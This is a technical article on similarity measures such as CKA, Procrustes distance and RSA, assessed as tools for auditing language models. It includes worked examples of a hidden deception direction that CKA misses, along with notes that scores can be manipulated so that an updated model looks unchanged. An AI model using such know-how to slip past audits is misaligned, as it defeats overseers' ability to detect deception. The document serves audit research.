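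A few high-variance directions can almost completely determine a CKA score. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found long runs of layers with very high CKA in networks that were large relative to their training data. A single principal component explained most of the variance in those layers, and the pattern nearly disappeared when they removed that component. A high score between two such layers is therefore little evidence that they are similar in any other respect.

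### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity scores on a task with known right answers. They trained ten small convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, starting each from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another. A match counted as correct if the two layers had the same position in their networks. With nine candidate layers, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

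| Score | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA | 80.6 to 99.3, depending on $\sigma$ |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without the denominator | 22.2 |
| CCA after discarding small components (SVCCA) | 15.1 |
| CCA weighted by importance (PWCCA) | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |

CKA's large advantage over CCA depended on the type of network. In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which they had trained to translate English into German. Every score did well on these networks, and CCA often did better than linear CKA. Later studies added other networks, and two of those studies included Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating one representation onto the other as closely as possible.

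| Study and networks | Linear CKA (%) | Procrustes (%) | CCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues, small convolutional network | 99.3 | – | 10.6 |
| Kornblith and colleagues, translation Transformer | 73.6 to 95.6 | – | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| Balogh and Jelasity, ResNet-18 | 96.1 | 19.2 | 12.5 (PWCCA) |
| Balogh and Jelasity, small vision Transformer | 34.8 | 18.3 | 8.3 (PWCCA) |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 69 | – | 50 (SVCCA) |
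| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 medium | 61 | – | 44 (SVCCA) |
| Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, small convolutional network | 94.4 | 66.0 | 12.5 |

The ranges for the translation Transformer cover four places in each sublayer where researchers can record activations. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) reports exactly 12.5% for CCA, the rate for guessing among eight layers, with no variation between networks. The test used 1,024 images, probably fewer than the number of neurons in any layer, so the theorem about invertible maps would explain the result.

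The results on language models matter most for audits, and they are less impressive. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) compared five copies each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Linear CKA picked the wrong layer in almost a third of cases for the smaller model and more for the larger one. A method that describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference activations did better, picking the right layer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 78% for the larger. The paper's own method builds a dictionary of example activations for each layer and measures how many examples two dictionaries share. It picked the right layer in 88% and 89% of cases.

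Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provide some evidence for preferring a fixed formula to a trained component. In model stitching, researchers connect the first half of one network to the second half of another through a small trained layer, and use the combined network's accuracy as a measure of similarity. Balogh and Jelasity tested this on layers within a single ResNet-18, where each layer should be most similar to itself. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance identified the matching layer every time, but stitching did so only 64% of the time. They argue that the stitching layer had learned to produce activations that led to correct answers but were unlike any the second half normally receives, which resembles the problem with powerful probes. The stitching problem disappeared when they instead fitted the connecting layer to reproduce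 the target activations.

The layer-matching test shows that CKA can rank layers by similarity when a true match exists. It doesn't provide a threshold above which an auditor could call two models related, because every pair of networks tested shared an architecture and training data. A measure also does better on the test if it ignores differences between training runs, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model has changed may care about differences of about that size.

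Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that CKA can fail to detect differences in how networks divide work among their neurons. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave half of them a penalty that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Average CKA was 0.976 both between specialised and ordinary networks and between different ordinary networks. But the specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits, and their accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28.2%, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary ones. CKA can be the same despite this specialisation because it is invariant to rotation, and a rotation can spread one specialised neuron's work over a hundred others without changing the Gram matrix.

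### CKA as an average over random probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA is equivalent to training probes on two networks for random tasks and measuring how well the probes' outputs agree.

1. Choose a target $z$ with one number for each of the $M$ inputs, such as +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one.

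2. Choose the weights $w$ of a linear probe on the first network to maximise
$$\frac{1}{M}z^\top X w - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$
The first term rewards agreement with the target and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^* = X^\top z/(Mb)$.

3. Apply the probe to the inputs. Its scores, which Harvey and colleagues call a readout, are $Xw^* = Kz/(Mb)$. The same procedure on the second network gives $Lz/(Mb)$.

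4. Take the inner product of the two readouts, $z^\top K L z/(Mb)^2$, as a measure of their agreement.

5. Average this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$. Then
$$\mathbb{E}[z^\top K L z] = \text{tr}\left(KL\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\right) = \text{tr}(KL) = \sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

This is the numerator of CKA. The denominator comes from the same average for each network compared with itself, and the constants $M$ and $b$ cancel.

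Labels chosen by coin toss satisfy the condition in step 5, so we can check the result by averaging over all sixteen ways to label the four sentences +1 or −1. The four labellings that sort the sentences by truth or by topic each give $z^\top K L z = 256$. The eight that single out one sentence each give 128, and the remaining four give 0. The average is 128, as before.

The random labels here sample every direction in which inputs could differ, and the score depends on whether the two networks' probes respond in the same way. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels for a different purpose. When half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the weights in step 2 point from the mean activation of one class to the mean of the other. CKA is "probe-free" in the sense that the formula gives the average without anyone training these probes.

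The same derivation explains why CCA is so permissive. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout, $\lVert Xw \rVert^2/M$, instead of the size of the weights, the probe becomes an ordinary least-squares fit and the normalised average becomes the CCA score. With at least as many neurons as inputs, least squares can usually reproduce any set of coin-toss labels exactly. The probes on both networks then output the same labels, so they agree perfectly whatever the networks have learned. CKA's penalty prevents this by favouring patterns that the network represents with large activations.

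Averaging the squared difference between the two readouts, instead of their inner product, gives a distance equal to $\lVert K - L \rVert_F^2$ up to a constant. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that this squared distance has an unbiased estimator, while CKA has none, but they do not recommend any measure over the others.

### Procrustes distance is stricter

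For two centered representations with the same number of neurons, Procrustes distance is

$$P(X, Y) = \min_{R}\,\lVert X - YR \rVert_F$$

where $R$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. Williams, Kunz and colleagues, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), point out that this is a true metric. In particular, the distance from one network to another is never longer than the route through a third. CKA doesn't have this property. For single-neuron layers, it is the squared correlation. If neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.87, neurons 2 and 3 also 0.87, and neurons 1 and 3 only 0.5, the CKA scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Treating 1 − CKA as a distance, each short step is 0.25 but the direct route is 0.75. An auditor who compares each release of a model only with the previous one can add up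 Procrustes distances to get an upper limit on the total change, but can't do this with 1 − CKA.

Harvey and colleagues also worked out how Procrustes distance constrains the average decoding distance. Let $D^2$ be the average squared difference between readouts, and scale both representations so that their total variance is 1. Then

$$\frac{P^4}{R_\Delta} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R_\Delta}$$

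Here $R_\Delta$ is the participation ratio of $K - L$, roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the two Gram matrices is spread. It is at least 2 under this scaling. The upper bound shows that $D$ must be small when $P$ is small, so two networks with nearly the same shape have similar readouts on average. Networks with similar readouts on average can still differ in shape, because when $R_\Delta$ is large, many small differences add up in $P$ but have little effect on $D$. The lower bound is then close to zero even when $P$ is large.

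An invented case shows how far apart the two measures can be. Each of two networks has half of its variance in one direction, which they share. The other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that the other network doesn't represent at all. Then $D^2$ is only 0.005 and CKA is 0.99, but $P$ is 1.0, about 71% of its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. The shared direction accounts for half of the variance but almost all of the CKA score, because the score depends on the squares of the variances:

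$$\text{CKA} = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 100 \times 0.005^2} \approx 0.99$$

Yet Procrustes distance did much worse than CKA at matching layers in image networks. These results are compatible because separately trained networks may differ in many minor directions, and a strict measure counts those differences even when they are irrelevant to a layer's position. The choice between a strict measure and a looser one therefore depends on whether the minor directions matter for the claim in question.

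### A deception audit has one target

Suppose, in the invented case above, that one of the first network's 100 private directions distinguishes deceptive from honest answers. A linear probe could separate the two kinds of answer perfectly in the first network but would do no better than guessing in the second, even though CKA is 0.99. If the first network were a trusted earlier version and the second an update, an auditor could not tell from the high score that the old deception probe had stopped working. The next section covers experiments that delete such directions from real models.

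The average is a poor guide to a single target because CKA gives equal weight to every possible labeling, and nearly all of them are meaningless. With 1,000 transcripts, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label them as deceptive or honest, and only one is correct. Harvey and colleagues show that the best and worst agreement for any target of fixed length are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{2}(KL + LK)$, and the smallest can be negative. For example, two single-neuron layers with a correlation of 0.9 have a CKA of 0.81, but their readouts have opposite signs for the target $z = x - y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two neurons' centered activations scaled to length 1. This example is extreme because neither neuron predicts the target well, but it shows that a high average doesn't guarantee that the readouts agree even in sign.

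At a CKA of exactly 1, two representations are identical up to rotation and uniform scaling, so any linear probe on one has an exact counterpart on the other. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove more generally that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they support every task derived from that input equally well. The reverse doesn't hold, since two networks can be equally good at one task and differ in everything else. Real scores are below 1, and the remaining difference could lie in any direction, including the one that matters to the auditor. Even a perfect score applies only to the inputs tested. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states that for the result to extend further, those inputs must be enough to determine the networks' behaviour across the whole task.

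An auditor can instead choose a single target $z$ and compute $z^\top K L z$, which Harvey and colleagues suggest may be useful for testing specific hypotheses. To apply this to deception, the auditor would set $z$ to +1 for deceptive transcripts and −1 for honest ones. The score would then measure whether the two networks' simplest deception probes agree. But this needs the labelled examples that CKA was supposed to make unnecessary. It also brings back confounds, because two probes that both detect length will agree very well.

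## Deleting principal components: what similarity scores miss

An auditor who compares two models needs a similarity measure that responds to changes that affect what a network can do and ignores changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call these requirements sensitivity and specificity in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, the version of CCA that weights directions by importance. They found that CKA was insensitive and PWCCA was unspecific, with Procrustes distance in between.

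### Two tests on BERT

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training. These models behave similarly, so a layer in one should be closer to the same layer in the other than to distant layers in its own network. PWCCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers.

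For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between the same layer in two models trained with different random seeds.

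| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

BERT's layers have 768 neurons, so only about 23 principal components were left when CKA registered a difference. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had already lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

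The formulas explain the order of the last two rows. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th component, and suppose that only the $r$ largest components remain. If we scale both representations to a total variance of 1 before computing the Procrustes distance $P$, then

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} \qquad\qquad P^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}}$$

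CKA depends on the squared variances of the principal components, while Procrustes distance depends on the variances themselves. In a hypothetical layer with 768 components, where the $i$-th has variance $1/i$, deleting all but the first 23 removes 48% of the variance but only 2.5% of the sum of squared variances. CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.987, while the Procrustes distance $P$ is 0.75, more than half of its maximum of 1.41.

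Variation between seeds is a demanding baseline, though. An auditor checking an update against the previous version of the same model could instead compare the score with the much smaller differences that harmless updates produce. If those updates never brought CKA below 0.999, a score of 0.987 would stand out. The BERT result shows that the deletion changed CKA little compared with the variation between seeds, which matters most when the two models come from separate training runs.

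### Comparing the scores with behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced these two tests with a larger benchmark. They assembled collections of networks, took the most accurate network in each as the reference, and measured every other network's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. A good distance measure should rank the networks in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

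| What differs between the networks | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
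| Seed of an image network | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

The third row is the most encouraging for audits. It covers 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading examples, where the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary examples only, and still found a moderate correlation with failures on the misleading ones. This also complicates the specificity test, because some of the variation between seeds evidently reflects real differences in behaviour.

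Every measure failed in the last three rows, with correlations that were weak for antonyms and close to zero for numerical reasoning and corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these collections, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. Either way, an auditor can't count on a score computed from ordinary inputs to predict how a model will behave on unusual ones.

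Procrustes distance had the best average on the language tasks, at 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA, but no measure has consistently ranked first in later benchmarks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on models of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests relate similarity to differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use networks that should differ by design, for instance because some learned from random labels. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and 11th on graph models. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

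One of the *ReSi* tests resembles an auditor's problem fairly closely. *ReSi* added an artificial feature to the training data that gave away the correct label, more reliably for some groups of networks than for others, so that the groups learned to rely on it to different degrees. It then checked whether each measure rated networks in the same group as more similar to each other than to the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network but only 0.38 for BERT, and no measure scored above 0.64 on BERT. Two other *ReSi* tests used BERT models that differed only in their training seed. CKA's correlation with differences in their accuracy was −0.06, but its correlation with differences in their individual predictions was 0.48. The choice of behaviour therefore matters, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

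*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how well a measure separates families of image models, such as convolutional networks and Transformers. Its main statistic, $d'$, is the difference between average similarity within and across families, divided by the typical standard deviation. On 35 models, RSA scored 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual neurons) 3.59, Procrustes distance 3.03, and prediction by an unrestricted linear map 2.02. CKA was not tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures discriminate better, but their criterion assumes that families ought to look different, and they acknowledge that models from different families sometimes converge on similar representations. RSA did not stand out in *ReSi*, so its lead here may be due more to the task than to the measure.

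### How one input can collapse CKA

CKA can also make the opposite mistake and report a large difference where little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if we leave a subset $S$ of the inputs where it is and move the activations of all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered version tends to

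$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{R}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of their centered activations, $\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the centered activations, and $R$ is the participation ratio of all the centered activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread.

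Because centering removes any shift common to all inputs, moving every input except one is equivalent to moving that one alone. For an input of average length among $n$ inputs, the limit of CKA is $\sqrt{R}/(n-1)$. In the four-sentence example, $R$ is 2, so if neuron 1's response to "Paris is in France" grows without limit, CKA with the original layer falls to 0.47. With 10,000 inputs and $R = 25$, it falls to 0.0005. The probe on neuron 1 still separates true from false perfectly. CKA again falls because it squares variances, which lets a sufficiently extreme input create one component that outweighs everything the two versions have in common.

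Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using its last hidden layer and 10,000 images. They moved a whole class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to almost 0, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving one image had a similar effect, but only when they moved it very far. Such outliers occur in practice. Nguyen and colleagues had already traced the long runs of similar layers in large image networks to a few dominant images.

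Noise can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a $k$-dimensional representation with a rotated copy that has strong random noise in many additional neurons. CKA between the two is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ for $P$ inputs, or about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, even though the copy contains the whole original. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their CKA tends to 0. A low score therefore can't certify that a model has changed in any way that matters.

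High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found high CKA among the early layers of a network trained on real labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. Yet the filters in those layers looked very different, and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

CKA scores can also be manipulated. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs while moving the CKA between its layers toward values they chose. The network's accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all its layers look similar, and 85.4% after they made them look dissimilar. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. In one of the retrained networks, they found that training had pushed part of a single class away from the other images, much as in their theorem.

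These manipulations changed scores between layers of one network, whereas an audit would usually compare two networks. The same technique could presumably manipulate scores between networks too, so a developer who knew which inputs the auditor would use could train a model to look unchanged. Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA, but they advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it normally is in an audit.

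One response is to design measures that ignore harmless shifts. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a measure that stays stable when a shift keeps the classes linearly separable, and that matches layers about as well as CKA. This solves the problem only for known classes, because a shift that leaves ten kinds of image separable could still create or destroy a distinction that nobody labelled.

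### Why small changes vanish

The insensitivity to small changes follows from the formula for CKA. Let $K$ be the centered Gram matrix of the first representation and $K + \Delta$ that of the second, and let $\langle K, \Delta \rangle$ be the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The numerator of CKA is

$$\langle K, K+\Delta \rangle = \lVert K \rVert^2 + \langle K, \Delta \rangle$$

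and the denominator is

$$\lVert K \rVert\,\lVert K+\Delta \rVert \approx \lVert K \rVert^2 + \langle K, \Delta \rangle + \frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 - \frac{\langle K, \Delta \rangle^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2}\right)$$

The first-order term $\langle K, \Delta \rangle$ occurs in both and cancels when we divide. What remains is

$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{2\lVert K \rVert^2}\left(\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 - \frac{\langle K, \Delta \rangle^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2}\right)$$

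so a change one tenth as large in the Gram matrix lowers the score by only one hundredth as much. Geometrically, CKA is the cosine of an angle, and cosines are flat near zero. Two Gram matrices at an angle of 6 degrees have a CKA of 0.995.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, a study of how instructions alter a model's activations, express the same result in terms of the activations themselves. If the second representation is $Y = X + E$, then, apart from terms of third order and above,

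$$1 - \text{CKA} \le \frac{2\lVert E \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert}$$

*POUR* (2025), which proposes a way to make networks forget part of what they have learned, proves a looser bound. If we stretch some directions more than others, by amounts of order $\varepsilon$, CKA changes by at most order $\varepsilon$. *POUR* presents this stability as a reason to use CKA, since random variation in training won't disturb the score much. That is a fair argument when the change of interest is large, but the same stability can hide a small change from an auditor who is looking for one.

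### One new direction

Suppose a trusted model represents $M$ transcripts with activations $X$, which vary along $k$ uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. An updated model has the same activations plus one new neuron, whose activation is $+a$ on deceptive transcripts and $-a$ on honest ones. Half of the transcripts are deceptive, and the label is uncorrelated with the original $k$ directions. If $z$ is the list of labels, +1 or −1, the new Gram matrix is

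$$L = K + a^2 z z^\top$$

The $k$ original directions each contribute an eigenvalue of $M$ to both matrices, and the new neuron contributes an eigenvalue of $a^2M$ to $L$. This gives $\langle K, L \rangle = M^2k$, $\lVert K \rVert = M\sqrt{k}$ and $\lVert L \rVert = M\sqrt{k + a^4}$, and therefore

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{k + a^4}} = \left(1 + \frac{a^4}{k}\right)^{-1/2}$$

For $k = 50$ and $a = 0.5$, CKA is 0.9994. Yet a linear probe that reads only the updated model's new neuron separates deceptive from honest transcripts perfectly, while the best linear probe on the old model does no better than guessing.

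The drop in the score grows with the fourth power of $a$. The new neuron doesn't overlap with anything in $X$, so the change in the Gram matrix is of second order in $a$, and CKA squares that change. Usama and Chang's bound would allow a drop of about 0.07 here, more than a hundred times the actual drop. The table, again with $k = 50$, shows how slowly the score falls as the new signal grows, even though the probe is perfect in every row.

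| $a$ | New neuron's share of the variance | CKA | Procrustes distance (maximum 1.41) | Largest eigenvalue of $(L-K)/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.999999 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.9994 | 0.071 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.990 | 0.140 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.870 | 0.275 | 4 |

CKA would fall below 0.95 only if the new neuron had more than twice the variance of any original direction. Procrustes distance is roughly proportional to $a$, so it is much more sensitive to a weak signal than CKA is, but the distance of 0.071 is only 5% of the maximum.

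Real activations are noisier than this, but noise doesn't change the results much. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the new neuron, the probe for $a = 0.5$ is 97.7% accurate and CKA is 0.9990.

### Looking for the worst case

CKA hides the new neuron because, as the previous section explained, it averages over all possible decoding targets. An auditor could instead search for the single target on which the two models disagree most. For a target $t$, the simplest probes on the two models produce the readouts $Kt/M$ and $Lt/M$, up to a constant. A worst-case decoding distance is the largest difference between them, relative to the length of the target:

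$$D_{\max} = \max_t \frac{\lVert (L-K)\,t \rVert}{M\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

This equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of $(L-K)/M$. In the example, the matrix is $a^2zz^\top/M$ and the eigenvalue is $a^2$, or 0.25 when $a = 0.5$. Each of the 50 shared directions has an eigenvalue of 1 in both models, so the disagreement is a quarter as large as the readout of a shared direction. The same disagreement nearly disappears in the average, where the mean squared difference between readouts is $a^4 = 0.0625$, compared with a mean squared readout of 50.

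The eigenvector is even more useful than the eigenvalue because here it is proportional to $z$, the list of labels. An auditor without labels could sort the transcripts by their eigenvector entries, read a few from each end, and discover that one group was deceptive.

The worst case that Harvey and colleagues define, the lowest alignment between two readouts, can't distinguish the example from a pair of identical representations. Centering makes every row of a Gram matrix sum to zero, so a target that gives all transcripts the same label produces a readout of zero in both models. The worst-case alignment can therefore never be above zero, and it is zero both for identical representations and in the example, whatever the value of $a$. Excluding the constant target wouldn't help when there are many more inputs than neurons, because many other targets then have readouts of zero as well.

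The worst-case distance avoids this by subtracting one model's Gram matrix from the other's, so it needs a reference model. In the updated model alone, the new neuron is one direction with a variance of 0.25 beside fifty with a variance of 1, and nothing marks it as suspicious. The reference must also lack the behaviour in question, because if the old model had the same neuron, the difference would be zero.

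Many harmless changes would produce an equally large distance. If an update strengthened one of the fifty shared directions by 12%, the eigenvalue would also be 0.25, but every probe would work as before. Scaling both models to the same total variance would correct for a uniform increase but not for this one. If the update had also taught the model to distinguish French from English transcripts, with $a = 1$, language would come first with an eigenvalue of 1 and deception second. A single outlier among 1,000 transcripts could also produce the same distance if it moved by 16 in a new direction, a little over twice the typical length of an activation. An auditor would at least recognise that case, because the eigenvector would single out one transcript.

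So the auditor would have to inspect several eigenvectors and compare their eigenvalues with a null distribution from harmless updates. If harmless updates regularly produced eigenvalues of 1, a value of 0.25 would not stand out, and the auditor would again need labels to find the deceptive direction.

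## Representational similarity analysis and confounded stimuli

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two tables of distances between the same inputs. It lets an auditor use labels without training a classifier on them. The labels define one table, as a hypothesis about which inputs should be close together.

The method comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). A brain scanner measures small blocks of tissue, an electrode measures single cells and a computational model has artificial units, so the columns of their data have no obvious pairing. A table of distances avoids this problem, as a Gram matrix does. In the same year, Kriegeskorte, Kiani, Bandettini and several co-authors used RSA to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with scans of people who had seen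 the same pictures. The two tables matched closely, and in both, living things were far from inanimate objects.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the activations for each pair of inputs. A common choice, which the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes, is one minus the correlation, which runs from 0 for matching patterns to 2 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance is another.
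2. Take the entries above the diagonal of each table, so that every pair counts once, and correlate the two lists. Most researchers use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances.
3. Compare the result with a null distribution from shuffling the inputs in one table.

### Six statements and a hypothesis table

Suppose a language model is selling a used car, and an auditor knows from the car's records which of the model's statements are honest. The activations come from an invented layer with two neurons.

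| Statement | Label | Words | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The brakes are worn. | Honest | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B. It had two previous owners. | Honest | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C. Someone repainted the left door after a crash. | Honest | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| D. This car has never been damaged. | Deceptive | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| E. The engine has only run 20,000 miles. | Deceptive | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| F. Another buyer is coming to see it this evening. | Deceptive | 9 | 9 | 4 |

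The Euclidean distances between the activations are:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 6 | 9.8 |
| **B** | | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **C** | | | 6 | 7.2 | 9 |
| **D** | | | | 4 | 3 |
| **E** | | | | | 5 |

The hypothesis table has a 0 for each of the six pairs with the same label and a 1 for each of the nine mixed pairs. If we rank the fifteen distances from smallest to largest, the average rank is 4.5 for the same-label pairs and 10.3 for the mixed ones. Spearman's correlation between the two tables is 0.67. Because the hypothesis table contains only two values, the maximum correlation is 0.85 when all fifteen distances differ.

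*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends a different coefficient, Kendall's $\tau_A$, for comparing a table of this kind with more detailed ones. In the paper's simulation, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude categorical tables above the true one, but $\tau_A$ did not. The choice would matter to an auditor checking whether a model distinguishes only honest from deceptive statements or also distinguishes several kinds of deception.

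The permutation test has to shuffle whole statements, not individual distances, because each statement contributes to five distances. Six statements have 720 possible orders, but there are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three. The true split scores higher than the other nine, so $p = 0.1$, which is the lowest value any layer could reach with six statements. Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven stimuli for this test, and their software requires 20. Ten honest and ten deceptive statements can be split into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways.

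With enough inputs, a tiny correlation can be strong evidence. In the earlier example where an update added a deception neuron to fifty existing directions, CKA fell only to 0.9994. If the other directions are normally distributed, the updated model's correlation with an honesty table is about 0.02, because the neuron contributes little to the distances. But with 1,000 transcripts, shuffled labels would almost never produce a correlation above 0.005. The labels make the difference detectable, though they don't establish that honesty is the cause.

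### Adding a length confound

A second layer has a single neuron, whose activation is the number of words in the statement. The layer has no information about honesty except what can be inferred from length. The honest statements have 4, 5 and 8 words, the deceptive ones have 6, 7 and 9, and the layer's correlation with the hypothesis table is −0.03.

Suppose the model then ends each deceptive statement with "and I would happily put that in writing". The phrase adds eight words, so the deceptive statements now have 14, 15 and 17. Every mixed pair is further apart than every same-label pair, and the score rises to 0.85, even though the layer still only counts words. The permutation test doesn't detect the problem, because the true split again scores higher than the other nine, and with ten statements of each kind the $p$-value could be tiny. The test can only show that the match is unlikely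 to be a coincidence, and here it isn't one, because length and honesty are correlated in this dataset.

Including the diagonal can inflate a score even without a confound. The diagonal holds the distance from each statement to itself, which is zero in both tables by construction. Adding these six zeros to the original data raises the word-counting layer's score from −0.03 to 0.42. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) points out that researchers typically don't measure the diagonal, although it should reflect how reliably the same condition produces the same pattern.

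The same confound affects comparisons between networks. The distance tables of our two layers have a correlation of 0.03 on the original statements and 0.60 after the padding, assuming that the first layer's activations stay the same. One of these layers separates honest from deceptive statements and the other measures length, so an auditor would be wrong to take the agreement as a sign of a shared honesty signal.

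### Networks that agree for different reasons

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of agreement in real networks. In what they call a mimic effect, different systems have similar distance tables because the features they rely on vary together in the stimuli. They also describe a modulation effect, in which the score between the same two systems changes with the choice of stimuli.

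In their simplest case, two systems process points on a plane. One responds to the straight-line distance between points and the other to the angle between them as seen from the origin. The two systems' tables correlate strongly when the points cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and lie in different directions. The correlation is low when the points cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction.

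They then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, each with one added pixel whose position indicated the picture's class. These networks learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly with it and close to chance without it. A network trained on the ordinary pictures ignored it. In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the network trained on this version and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those distances, and it was low for every version when the pixel was removed.

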